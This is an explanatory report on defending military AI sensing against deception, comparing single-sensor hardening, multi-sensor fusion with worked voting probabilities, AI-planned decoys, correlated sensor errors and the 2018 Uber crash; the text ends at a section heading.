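A radar would help the analyst find the trucks that a failing camera misses, but the same money could buy training images for the camera or decoys to confuse the enemy's sensors. Some specialists would put most of the effort into repairing and protecting each sensor. Others see combining different sensors as the main remedy. A more pessimistic group expects deception to improve as quickly as detection, whatever sensors an army buys. These views differ mainly in emphasis, and researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that does much of its work for the armed forces, have argued for all three.

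### Repairing and protecting each sensor

One reason to concentrate on the single sensor is that it is hard to fool outside a laboratory. Researchers published thousands of papers on adversarial attacks between 2013 and 2020. Zhang and colleagues, who tested printed patterns on a Jeep, also tried to reproduce published attacks. Many worked, but some did not, and the researchers suspect that part of the literature reports "cherry-picked examples". They conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the American armed forces than academic research suggests. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also warns that many academic attacks are designed without regard to operational conditions and may fail in the real world.

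Zhang and colleagues go further on radar. Leaving aside tampering inside the computer, they found no weakness introduced by a radar's recognition model that an opponent would be likely to exploit in the field. They are more worried about speech-processing models, where published attacks are getting closer to practical use.

Retraining a model against an attack is also often trivial once the defender has examples of it, so Zhang and colleagues think an opponent may get only one use out of an attack that the defender discovers. They compare this with the contest over radar and radio in the Second World War, when it helped to notice quickly that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement. But the defender may not notice an attack, especially one that causes missed detections.

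If physical attacks are hard and short-lived, a sensible opponent may try to break into the computers instead. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* considers this often more practical than a calculated pattern, provided the attacker can get in, and examines the model, its data, the surrounding software and the hardware as possible targets. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks. This includes controlling who can change the training images and checking that the model on a drone is still the one its developers released.

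Protection in this sense need not involve a tougher model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that the design of the whole system, and of the work around it, can be an effective defence, and gives guidelines for when a more robust model is still worth pursuing. A model can be wrong fairly often without much harm if it only suggests where to send the next drone, but not if it chooses targets for a missile.

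Every added sensor also has drawbacks. A small drone has to lift and power it. The sensor needs its own model and training data, which the defender must protect and update. Sharing only reports adds little traffic, perhaps a kilobyte per detection, but sharing live video takes several megabits per second, and radio links near the front are often poor. The sensors may also observe a target at different times. If a radar satellite passes twenty minutes after the drone, a moving truck may be too far away for the satellite's report to confirm the drone's.

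None of these works recommends relying on one sensor. Zhang and colleagues favour combining several, while the other three deal with AI systems much more broadly than battlefield sensing. They support having an army first find out what an opponent can realistically do to a system and fix easily exploited weaknesses before it buys more hardware.

### Combining sensors of different kinds

The argument for combining sensors is that a trick usually exploits the physics of only one. Zhang and colleagues built their study around a scenario of how this could work, in which the American side looks for one valuable enemy asset with a camera, a synthetic aperture radar and radio interception. People can study only a small part of the data, so models examine all of it. A fusion system then compares the detections from all three sources and assesses whether the asset is really there. People review the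 positive results because so much depends on them.

The enemy can paint or cover the asset, but a printed pattern that confuses the camera's model would not fool the radar or the radio receiver. Hiding from the radar takes other measures, none of which stops the asset's radio from transmitting. The enemy could park the asset behind a hill, but does not control the direction from which the radar views it. Power lines can obscure small objects from some angles, but they are not available everywhere. Radar-absorbing paint is so expensive that Zhang and colleagues think an army is unlikely to use it on ground equipment.

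Zhang and colleagues expect a determined opponent to beat the combination eventually, but want fusion to make that require far more resources. They tested each kind of sensor separately, not a combined system, and base their case for fusion on those results and a crash investigation. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian after two of its three types of sensor had failed to identify her correctly, which is one reason they consider a simple majority vote too crude.

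A majority vote is still the easiest way to see why engineers are attracted to fusion. Take the three example sensors, with their 10 percent of misses and 1 percent of false alarms. Suppose the system puts a vehicle on the map when at least two of them report it, and suppose their errors are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely. The vote misses a vehicle if exactly two sensors miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

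3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

It raises a false alarm if at least two sensors report the same empty spot:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Misses fall from 10 to 2.8 percent and false alarms from 1 to about 0.03 percent. The effect on the map is larger than these rates suggest, because the false alarms came from thousands of empty spots. With 100 vehicles among 10,000 spots, the possible rules compare as follows:

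| Rule for showing a vehicle | Vehicles shown | False symbols | Share of symbols that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90 | 99 | 48 percent |
| Any one of three reports it | 100 | 294 | 25 percent |
| Two of three report it | 97 | 3 | 97 percent |
| All three report it | 73 | 0 | almost 100 percent |

Accepting a report from any one sensor finds nearly every vehicle, but the real ones are hard to pick out among the false symbols. Requiring all three sensors to agree misses more than a quarter of the vehicles. The two-of-three rule reduces both misses and false alarms compared with a single sensor, which moving that sensor's threshold cannot do. To match the rule, a single sensor would need to cut its misses by more than two thirds and its false alarms to about a thirtieth of their current rate.

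The vote also reduces the harm when one sensor fails. If new paint reduced the camera's detection rate to 30 percent, the vote would still find about 86 of the 100 vehicles, mostly through the two sensors that the paint does not affect. But all these figures hold only if the sensors err independently. If the three sensors always erred at the same spots, the vote would do no better than one of them.

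The most committed supporter of fusion here is the Air Force Research Laboratory, the US Air Force's main research centre, which develops fusion systems for finding mobile targets and ballistic missiles under camouflage. It considers single-sensor recognition less robust to natural and enemy-made difficulties, and says fusion finds more real targets and reduces false alarms from decoys. It answers the complaint about cost by saying that combining sensors the forces already own brings an improvement into service sooner than developing a new generation of sensors.

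In one of the laboratory's experiments, researchers used artificial data to test a visible and near-infrared camera combined with a mid-wave thermal camera. The thermal camera made up for the other camera's poor results at night, and the other camera helped in the early morning, when targets blended into the background in the thermal image. The combination did better than either camera alone in several kinds of light. However, the laboratory's description gives no error rates, and the experiment varied the lighting but not the enemy's behaviour. An opponent might study the thermal camera to choose when to act, so the result supports the claim about natural conditions better than the one about decoys.

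Other parts of the Air Force besides the laboratory want more fusion. RAND's *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Air Force, examines what data, technology and policies the service will need over the next decade, with a focus on combining several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets.

### Expecting deception to keep pace

The pessimists point to earlier promises that were not met. At the turn of the century, Admiral Bill Owens, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that American commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal, then both at RAND, quote him in *Military Deception* (War on the Rocks, 2019), an article for a US government commission on artificial intelligence. They argue that AI may help those who hide at least as much as those who search.

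Deceivers have always had an advantage in principle, because they know the truth and can assume that the other side is looking for clues to it. Armies have exploited this only occasionally. Geist and Blumenthal explain that planning was unsystematic, even for successes as brilliant as the British effort to make Germany expect the 1944 invasion at Calais. Commanders also hesitated to commit men and equipment to a ruse that the enemy might see through.

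Software could do the planning systematically. Geist and Blumenthal call such software a "fog of war machine", an automated planner that makes the other side's knowledge worse. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a later version that would direct physical and electronic decoys, produce false radio traffic, move troops while satellites are out of view, and sometimes deliberately show real forces when that adds to the confusion. Planning then becomes an optimisation problem in which the software looks for the combination of these measures that leaves the opponent most uncertain, within limits on decoys, fuel, people and time.

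This can work even if the forces remain visible. Suppose a missile launcher stands among 19 decoys that the enemy cannot tell from it, and the enemy has five missiles. The chance of hitting the launcher is 5 in 20, or 25 percent, even if sensors have found all 20 objects. Decoys can also mislead the two-of-three vote. Suppose 300 decoys are added to the 100 vehicles, and each has a 50 percent chance of registering as a vehicle on at least two of the three sensors. The map now shows about 97 vehicles, 150 decoys and three ordinary false alarms, so the share of symbols that stand for real vehicles drops from 97 to 39 percent. The vote's false alarm rate of 0.03 percent is still correct, but it applies to empty spots and does not count decoys.

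Geist and Blumenthal proposed producing the false signals with generative adversarial networks, which at the time made convincing pictures of people who do not exist. In such a network, one model produces fakes and another tries to distinguish them from real examples. Each improves in response to the other, until the fakes are hard to detect. The fakes could just as well be radar or heat signatures of military equipment. Newer methods have since overtaken these networks for making pictures, but the argument does not depend on the method. Forces could also arrange decoys, signals and real equipment on the ground into scenes that make no sense, so that neither analysts nor models can interpret them.

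Zhang and colleagues suggest that decoys could help the side searching for targets, because it can retrain its model on every decoy it exposes. Geist and Blumenthal expect the opponent to prevent this. A model needs reliable examples of both real and fake signals to tell them apart, and an army can limit how often its real signals are heard and add artificial flaws to them so that they look fake too. Who is right depends on whether the searching side ever learns the truth about enough objects. A drone can reveal a plywood tank within minutes by flying close to it, but an intelligence service might have to wait until after the war to learn whether radio traffic from a headquarters far behind the front was real.

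The hider also has better data, because it can measure its own vehicles from every angle while the finder works with incomplete and possibly false information. But a deception planner also needs to know which sensors are watching and what the enemy believes, and it can easily be wrong about both. It has to get real soldiers to put the right decoy in the right place at the right time, without confusing their own side. The deception planners Geist and Blumenthal describe are hypothetical machines. Geist later expanded the argument into a book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), about the search for nuclear forces, where a few missed launchers can decide whether a first strike is worth attempting.

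RAND returned to the subject in January 2026 with *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), which treats hiding versus finding as one of four basic contests. The other three are quantity versus quality, central versus local command, and attack versus defence in computer networks. The report recommends that American forces use AI in ways that rely on mass and deception, among other things. Mass and deception go together because cheap uncrewed vehicles can serve as decoys in large numbers. They can also carry sensors in large numbers, so falling prices help the finder as well as the hider. According to ScienceBlog, the report argues that the fog of war might even thicken, and that a hider with cheap decoys can keep a much better-equipped opponent uncertain.

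Other writers accept part of this. Layton's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021), a study for the Australian Defence College, bases its plans for future battles on the idea that AI is excellent at finding hidden objects but easy to fool, so an army should use it to "find and fool". The Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* concedes that many sensors make it harder to conceal an operation, but sees more opportunities to exploit what enemy commanders already expect. New America, a Washington research institute, includes uncrewed systems, AI and 3D printing among the technologies changing military deception.

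### Is the matching problem too hard for computers?

The 2026 report also contains a mathematical argument. In ScienceBlog's summary, information fusion is "NP-hard" and no amount of processing power guarantees a solution in time. Nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer to an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In fusion, the difficulty lies in data association, which means matching reports to objects.

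Matching reports from two sensors is easy. Suppose a camera and a radar each report the same 1,000 trucks. Software gives every possible pair of camera and radar reports a mismatch score, which is low if the positions, speeds and types agree, and looks for the pairing with the lowest total. The Hungarian algorithm, a method from the 1950s, finds it in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of trucks. For 1,000 trucks that is about a billion steps, which a modern computer can do in seconds.

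A third sensor changes this, because matching two sensors at a time can give the wrong result. Take two trucks, each reported once by a camera, a radar and a radio receiver. Each sensor numbers its reports 1 and 2, but one sensor's number 1 may be another's number 2. The total mismatch for each way of pairing two sensors is:

| Sensors | 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 | 1 with 2 and 2 with 1 |
|---|---|---|
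| Camera and radar | 10 | 11 |
| Camera and radio | 1 | 5 |
| Radar and radio | 5 | 1 |

Software that starts with the camera and the radar will pair the camera's 1 with the radar's 1, because 10 is less than 11. Whichever way it then adds the radio reports, the total comes to 16. The slightly worse pairing of camera and radar would have let it match the radio well to both, for a total of 13. It can find that combination only by considering all three sensors together.

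Two trucks give four combinations to try, and ten give about 13 trillion. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would need just under four hours for ten trucks and more than seven years for twelve. Much more efficient methods exist than trying every combination, but every known method that guarantees the best answer can become too slow to be practical on the hardest cases.

Battlefield software rarely has to solve the hardest cases, because it can rule out most combinations at once. A truck in one valley, for example, cannot have produced an echo in the next. If 60 trucks are spread over 20 places with three trucks at each, there are only 36 combinations per place, or 720 in all. For larger groups, engineers can use approximate methods such as Lagrangian relaxation. This method temporarily drops the rule that each report from the third sensor belongs to only one truck, replaces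 it with a penalty for breaking the rule, and solves the easier two-sensor problem. It then adjusts the penalties and tries again. Each round also gives a lower limit on the total that any solution can reach. If the software has found a solution with a total of 13.2 and the limit is 13, there is little reason to keep looking for a lower one.

Software can also postpone the decision by using a multi-hypothesis tracker, which keeps several plausible matchings and drops the poor ones as new reports arrive. Zhang and colleagues recommend something like this instead of a vote because it keeps past evidence that a vote discards.

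An opponent can make the problem harder again by crowding vehicles and decoys together, so that the software cannot divide them into small groups. Many matchings then fit the reports almost equally well, and the one with the lowest score may be wrong, even if a perfect computer finds it. Better information, such as another look from a different direction, would help more than extra processing power. The computational argument therefore adds little to the simpler point that good decoys leave the evidence ambiguous.

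Geist and Blumenthal's own version is more modest and holds up better. They argue that fusion software has to use approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers, and that an opponent might learn to cause these errors. Many trackers assume, for instance, that one vehicle produces at most one report per sensor and that it can't accelerate beyond some limit. Two trucks driving almost bumper to bumper may then share a single track, and when they separate, the software has to guess which one to follow. Testing is needed to show whether an opponent can exploit such weaknesses reliably. Some analysts make a more serious charge, which Geist and Blumenthal present as contested, that the usual methods are unsound and may give wrong answers even with good data and no approximation errors.

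### Where the views overlap and where they part

Zhang and colleagues recommend retraining, secrecy and fusion in the same report, so they belong under both repair and combination. Geist wrote the 2019 article with Blumenthal and co-wrote the 2026 report with six others, and RAND lists the 2019 article among its own commentaries. The views also overlap outside RAND. The Air Force Research Laboratory makes the strongest case for fusion, but another of its experiments with artificial data supports repairing the single sensor. A classifier generalised poorly to kinds of light that were missing from its training data, but adding a few examples of each kind helped significantly. The 2026 report also offers some support for protection, as it suggests that AI could reduce the number of flaws in new software, which would help defenders against intruders.

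RAND's conclusions seem to conflict mostly because the studies address different questions. Zhang and colleagues found a low risk from calculated patterns that hide a real object, and explicitly left decoys for later work. Geist and his co-authors mainly study false objects and confusion. An army could therefore have a camera that is hard to fool with a printed pattern and still record many plywood decoys on its map as real tanks.

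The three views do disagree on some questions of fact. The case for fusion depends on sensors failing at different spots, and the 2.8 percent figure is too optimistic if smoke or woodland blinds several of them at once. It also depends on combining their reports so that one deceived sensor cannot outweigh two accurate ones, and a neural network trained on all three may not weigh them so evenly.

The cost of deception matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues expect it to rise steeply when an opponent has to fool a camera, a radar and a receiver at once, but Geist and Blumenthal expect software to make such coordination routine. Counting votes cannot show who is right, because that depends on how much a decoy that fools all three sensors costs compared with the sensors and weapons it wastes.

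Those who would protect each sensor first also doubt whether the links that fusion needs will work in a war. An opponent who cannot fool the radar may be able to jam its connection or send a false report that appears to come from it.

Even with working links, the sensors will sometimes disagree. For example, a camera may report a tank where the radar reports nothing. Supporters of fusion see this as a useful warning that something is wrong with one of the sensors. But an enemy planning a deception may have intended the disagreement, because the headquarters now has to send another drone or wait. Which side gains more depends on how quickly the headquarters can resolve the disagreement and how many other disagreements are waiting to be resolved.

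## Do different sensors fail at the same time?

The two-of-three vote misses only 2.8 percent of vehicles if the sensors err independently, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by another. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10 of the same 100 vehicles. If their misses are independent, the radar should miss about one of the ten vehicles that the camera missed. If it misses six of those ten, the misses are correlated, and the radar catches only four of the vehicles that the camera missed.

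In symbols, let A be the event that the camera misses a vehicle and B the event that the radar does. Their misses are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

which here gives 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The correlation ρ measures how far the sensors depart from this:

ρ = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))]

If each sensor errs with probability p, both err together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A ρ of 0 means the errors are independent, and a ρ of 1 means both sensors always miss the same vehicles. If each sensor misses 10 of 100 vehicles and six of those misses are shared, ρ is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56.

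The same correlation multiplies the chance of a shared error more when errors are rare. With ρ = 0.1, the chance that two of the example sensors miss the same vehicle rises from 1 to 1.9 percent, which is tolerable. The chance that both raise a false alarm at the same spot rises about elevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.11 percent.

### One cause, three misses

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several components fail together. Suppose some vehicles stand under trees so dense that all three sensors miss them, and that this explains a fifth of each sensor's misses. Each sensor still misses 10 percent overall, so separate tests of the sensors would reveal nothing unusual. The vote's miss rate follows in four steps:

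1. A fifth of 10 percent is 2 percent, so all three sensors miss 2 percent of the vehicles because of the trees.
2. Each sensor's other misses, 8 percent of all vehicles, fall among the remaining 98 percent. Its miss rate there is 0.08 / 0.98 = 0.0816.
3. These misses are independent, so among the remaining vehicles the vote misses 3 × 0.0816² × 0.9184 + 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0189.
4. In total it misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0189 ≈ 0.0385, or about 3.9 percent.

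If half of each sensor's misses are shared, the trees hide the same 5 percent of targets from every sensor. Each sensor misses 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526 of the remaining targets, and the vote misses 0.0080 of them. Overall, the vote misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0080 ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 percent, of all targets.

That is still better than the 10 percent of a single sensor. But sensors can share false alarms too. A tractor with its engine running may look like a military vehicle to a camera, a thermal camera and a radar alike. If the sensors share false alarms in the same proportion as misses, the map of 100 vehicles among 10,000 spots changes as follows:

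| Share of errors common to all three sensors | Vehicles the vote misses | False symbols | Share of symbols that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 percent | 3 | 97 percent |
| A fifth | 3.9 percent | 22 | just over 80 percent |
| Half | 5.8 percent | 50 | 65 percent |
| All | 10 percent | 99 | 48 percent |

When the sensors share a fifth of their errors, the vote misses one more vehicle in a hundred but puts seven times as many false symbols on the map. The extra sensors improved the map mainly by removing false alarms, and a modest overlap in errors undoes much of that improvement.

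A shared cause can weaken the vote even if it affects only two of the three sensors. If smoke causes a fifth of the misses of both the camera and the thermal camera, while the radar errs independently, the vote misses 4.1 percent. This is slightly worse than the 3.9 percent for a cause that blinds all three, because two misses are enough to lose the vote and more of the radar's misses now happen outside the smoke, where they can combine with a miss by either camera.

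### Weather, terrain and the shared platform

The argument that different sensors fail independently is based on physics. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) claims that some pairs of sensors, such as radar and camera, have completely uncorrelated errors. Bad weather affects the camera but hardly affects the radar, while irrelevant metal objects can mislead the radar but probably not the camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but the camera may miss an object while the lidar detects one that isn't there.

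This argument is based on how the sensors work and gives no measured error rates. "Completely" also seems too strong. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that a car's radar and lidar can both miss a stationary object because their software struggles to separate it from the background. It concludes that using sensors that work on different principles reduces shared failures but cannot eliminate them. That weakness should matter less for synthetic aperture radar, which works best on parked vehicles and is limited more by thick woodland and hills.

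*Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) describes trials on a research vessel in which smoke, fog, rain and chemical obscurants degraded both the visible-light and the infrared camera. An army that combined those two cameras with a radar would therefore rely mostly on the radar in smoke.

Terrain can correlate sensors' errors even if it never blinds a sensor completely. Suppose half the vehicles stand in the open, where each sensor misses 2 percent, and half stand near trees, where each misses 18 percent. Each sensor still misses 10 percent on average, and within each kind of terrain the sensors' misses are independent. Yet the vote misses 0.1 percent of the vehicles in the open and 8.6 percent of those near trees, or 4.3 percent overall. Sensors that perform worse in the same places will tend to miss the same vehicles, and most sensors work better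 on open ground than in a wood.

Sensors mounted on the same drone or ship share further causes of failure. Losing the drone removes all of them at once. Heat can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar, and dirt can cover a camera lens, a lidar window and a radar's cover at the same time. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists such faults for cameras, lidar and radar by origin, with a separate category for faults with several causes acting together. One sensor can also harm another. For example, a lidar's laser can permanently damage a camera's pixels.

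Some shared causes of failure lie outside the sensors. In one of Wright's trials, electromagnetic interference disturbed the ship's heading sensor, which the radar needs to orient its picture. The radar display jittered and gyrated, although nobody had attacked the radar itself. Digital and analogue radars from different manufacturers reacted similarly, so buying a second make of radar would not have helped. Sensors that rely on the same clock or satellite positioning are dependent in the same way.

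### Training data and network design

Three sensors with different physics can still have models with the same gaps. If a company trains all three models on one set of exercises, a vehicle that took part in none of them is new to every model. Labelling can also cause shared gaps. If staff mark the vehicles on the camera images and copy the marks to the radar and thermal recordings, any truck not visible in the camera images goes unmarked in all three sets of data, and every model learns to treat it as background.

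In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how much the mistakes of separately trained networks overlap. They trained pairs of simple networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Zhang and colleagues used for their attacks. The networks in each pair learned either from the same images or from different halves of the set.

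| | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors, same training images | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Correlation of errors, separate training images | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Using a different network design, or different random starting values for the weights, made almost no difference to the correlation. Training on separate images reduced it somewhat, but it remained far from zero. An extra penalty during training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the networks less accurate. The attacks of Zhang and colleagues also suggest that different models share weaknesses, since patterns computed on a substitute model fooled the real one.

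Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how certain the two networks were. The correlation was close to 1 for the most certain answers and between 0.23 and 0.45 for the least certain. So when one network was confidently wrong, the other was nearly always wrong too. Some of these images may be mislabeled, which would make the networks look worse than they are. Even so, agreement between two confident models is weaker evidence than it appears.

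In the example, if a cause common to all three sensors produced a correlation of 0.6, the vote would miss 6.7 percent of vehicles. That figure is probably too high for sensors of different kinds, because both networks in each of these pairs looked at the same picture. In a further test, Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing the networks three-dimensional digits from up to five directions. This lowered the correlation more effectively, but not enough to treat the errors as independent. They caution that the results do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

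No one seems to have published correlations between the failures of camera, thermal and radar models on the same military targets. The true figure for a good set of sensors is probably between 0 and 0.6, which puts the vote's miss rate between 2.8 and almost 7 percent.

Developers have a strong incentive to assume the lower end. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly proving that a car's AI perception is safer than a human's would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, while about 52 million would be enough for two independent systems tested separately. Developers who assume independence can therefore skip nearly all of the testing, including the tests that would show whether the systems are independent.

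### The 2018 Uber crash

When a self-driving Uber test car crashed in 2018, the decisive errors came from software that received data from all the sensors. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, the car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h), with a human operator behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software combined their data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".

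| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Standing still |
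| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's path |

The record does not attribute any of these classifications to a camera. The woman becomes visible on the forward camera's video only about two seconds before the impact. The system reported no sensor fault during the trip.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a lane. But each time the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. A single position does not show movement, so the software usually treated the newly classified object as stationary. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software used the typical goal to predict that the object would travel along the next lane. The woman walked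 steadily across the road for more than four seconds, and the software never predicted that she would cross. It could have predicted a crossing for a continuously detected pedestrian, but it never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the collision would already have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because the company feared false alarms. After that second, braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 miles an hour and killed her.

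Zhang and colleagues cite this crash as a reason to distrust a simple majority vote, and the NTSB's record supports them. A vote on the object's class could not have produced "pedestrian", because the record doesn't show any sensor reporting one. If the radar had kept reporting "vehicle" while the lidar reported the same, the vote would have confirmed the wrong class. A vote on whether an object was present would have succeeded about five seconds before the impact, when both radar and lidar had detected one, but the software already had that information. To predict where the object was going, it needed the object's history more than another classification.

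The sensors had recorded enough. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and replayed the crash data through the new version. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that this version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new version included other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.

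Volvo had fitted its own collision warning and emergency braking, but neither was an independent safeguard, because both switched off whenever Uber's system drove. One reason was that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

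The other safeguard was the operator, who looked down from six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. It called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, which makes the human check less reliable. An analyst who reviews the symbols on a battlefield map could well develop the same habit.

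### An opponent who chooses the place

The Uber crash was unplanned, but an enemy can make several sensors fail together. A correlation between sensor errors measured in peacetime is a poor guide to how often that will happen, because it reflects only the situations the testers happened to record. The correlation can change with the situation, and the enemy decides which situations the sensors encounter.

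Suppose the example sensors' misses are perfectly independent, and each miss depends on the place, such as a deep shadow for the camera or a power line for the radar. At least two sensors would miss a vehicle at 280 of the 10,000 spots, or 2.8 percent. An enemy with 100 vehicles who knows these spots can park all of them there, and the vote would miss every one, even though the test was conducted honestly and the sensors' misses were independent across the landscape.

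A real enemy would do less well. Some misses come from unpredictable noise, the best hiding places may be far from any useful road, and a radar can pass from an unexpected direction. But the enemy can learn much about its own hiding places by flying a drone with similar sensors over them, and it can use smoke and nets to create places where sensors work poorly. It also needs to defeat only two of the three sensors, so it can ignore the most difficult one.

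Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call it an open question whether more sensors make an AI system harder to deceive. They accept that several sensors complicate the enemy's task, but argue that the number of possible deceptions grows faster than the number of valid inputs. This shows that deceptions will exist, but not that an enemy can find them or carry them out in the field using nets and paint.

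### Choosing sensors that fail differently

The calculations suggest that a new sensor's value depends on the errors it shares with the others as well as on its own error rate. Three independent sensors that each miss almost 15 percent of vehicles do as well in the vote as three that each miss 10 percent but share half of their misses. An army with two excellent cameras may therefore gain more by adding a mediocre radar than by adding a third excellent camera.

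Engineers can make sensors differ in physics, training data, supplier and position. The evidence is strongest for different physics, since radar keeps working in smoke that degrades both kinds of camera. Separate training data lowered the correlation in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, but it leaves each model less to learn from when data are scarce.

Using different suppliers protects against one company's software bug and against a single theft that exposes every model, but the benefit is easy to overrate. Two companies may train on the same public images, and Wright's radars failed together because they relied on the same heading sensor. Buyers would have to ask what each product depends on, including where it gets its heading, time and training labels.

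Placing sensors in different positions helps against hills, tree lines and the loss of a single drone. But reports from different angles and times are harder to match, and this extra data association work offsets some of the benefit.

Joint tests can then show how many vehicles two sensors still both miss, which can't be learned from separate tests. Among 100 test vehicles, two independent sensors should both miss about one, and they would both miss five or more in fewer than one test in 200. A strong dependence therefore shows up quickly, but ruling out a weak one takes many more vehicles. Showing that the correlation is below 0.1 takes roughly 400, and showing that it is below 0.01 takes roughly 40,000.

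Possenti and colleagues have published software that makes part of this easier. Its 94 routines add faults at four levels of severity to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, so developers can degrade several sensors at once without waiting for bad weather. However, the faults are simulated, and they represent those of road vehicles.

Testing sensors against an opponent requires people who try to avoid detection. The testers could run the same exercise twice, once with vehicles parked at random and once with a team that knows all three sensors and chooses where and how to hide the vehicles. The difference between the two miss rates would show how much the protection from combining sensors depends on the enemy not knowing which sensors are in use.

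## Can one deceived sensor decide the combined result?

Suppose the enemy cannot make several sensors fail together, but has learned to fool one completely. The deceived sensor shows no sign of a fault, but its reports are false. How much damage this does depends on the rule that combines its reports with those of the other sensors. Some rules limit its influence to a fixed share, while others let it overturn any number of accurate reports.

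### Voting

Suppose a new paint makes the camera in the two-of-three vote miss every vehicle. A vehicle now appears on the map only if both remaining sensors detect it, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The vote finds 81 of the 100 vehicles, fewer than the 90 that either remaining sensor would find alone. The number of false symbols also drops from three to one, because a false alarm now requires both remaining sensors to make an error at the same spot. An officer who judged the system by its false alarms would think it had improved.

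The vote is much more reliable when a deceived sensor reports something that is not there than when it misses a real vehicle. If the enemy makes the camera report a tank at an empty spot, the tank appears on the map only if one of the other sensors also raises a false alarm there, which has a chance of about 2 percent. In both cases the deception works only if another sensor makes the same error by accident, and the example sensors miss vehicles ten times as often as they raise false alarms.

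| Rule for showing a vehicle | Vehicles found if one sensor always misses | Chance that a false vehicle on one sensor reaches the map |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three reports it | 99 percent | 100 percent |
| Two of three report it | 81 percent | 2 percent |
| All three report it | 0 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Three of five report it | 95 percent | 0.06 percent |

A rule that accepts any single report lets one deceived sensor fill the map, and a rule that requires unanimity lets it empty the map. With five sensors, three of the four undeceived ones have to detect the vehicle:

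4 × 0.90³ × 0.10 + 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.95

That compares with 99 percent if the enemy fools none of the five sensors. If the enemy fools two, the other three must all detect the vehicle, and the figure drops to 73 percent. These results also assume that the sensors' errors are independent.

A majority vote needs at least 2f + 1 sensors to keep f deceived ones from deciding every result by themselves. Three sensors meet that condition when one is deceived, but the vote still found fewer vehicles than a single good sensor, so meeting the condition doesn't guarantee accuracy.

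Voting also discards a lone detection, however clear it is. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, if only the radio receiver detects the hidden asset, a two-of-three vote drops the detection. A rule that accounts for the strength of each report could keep it as a possibility.

### Multiplying the evidence

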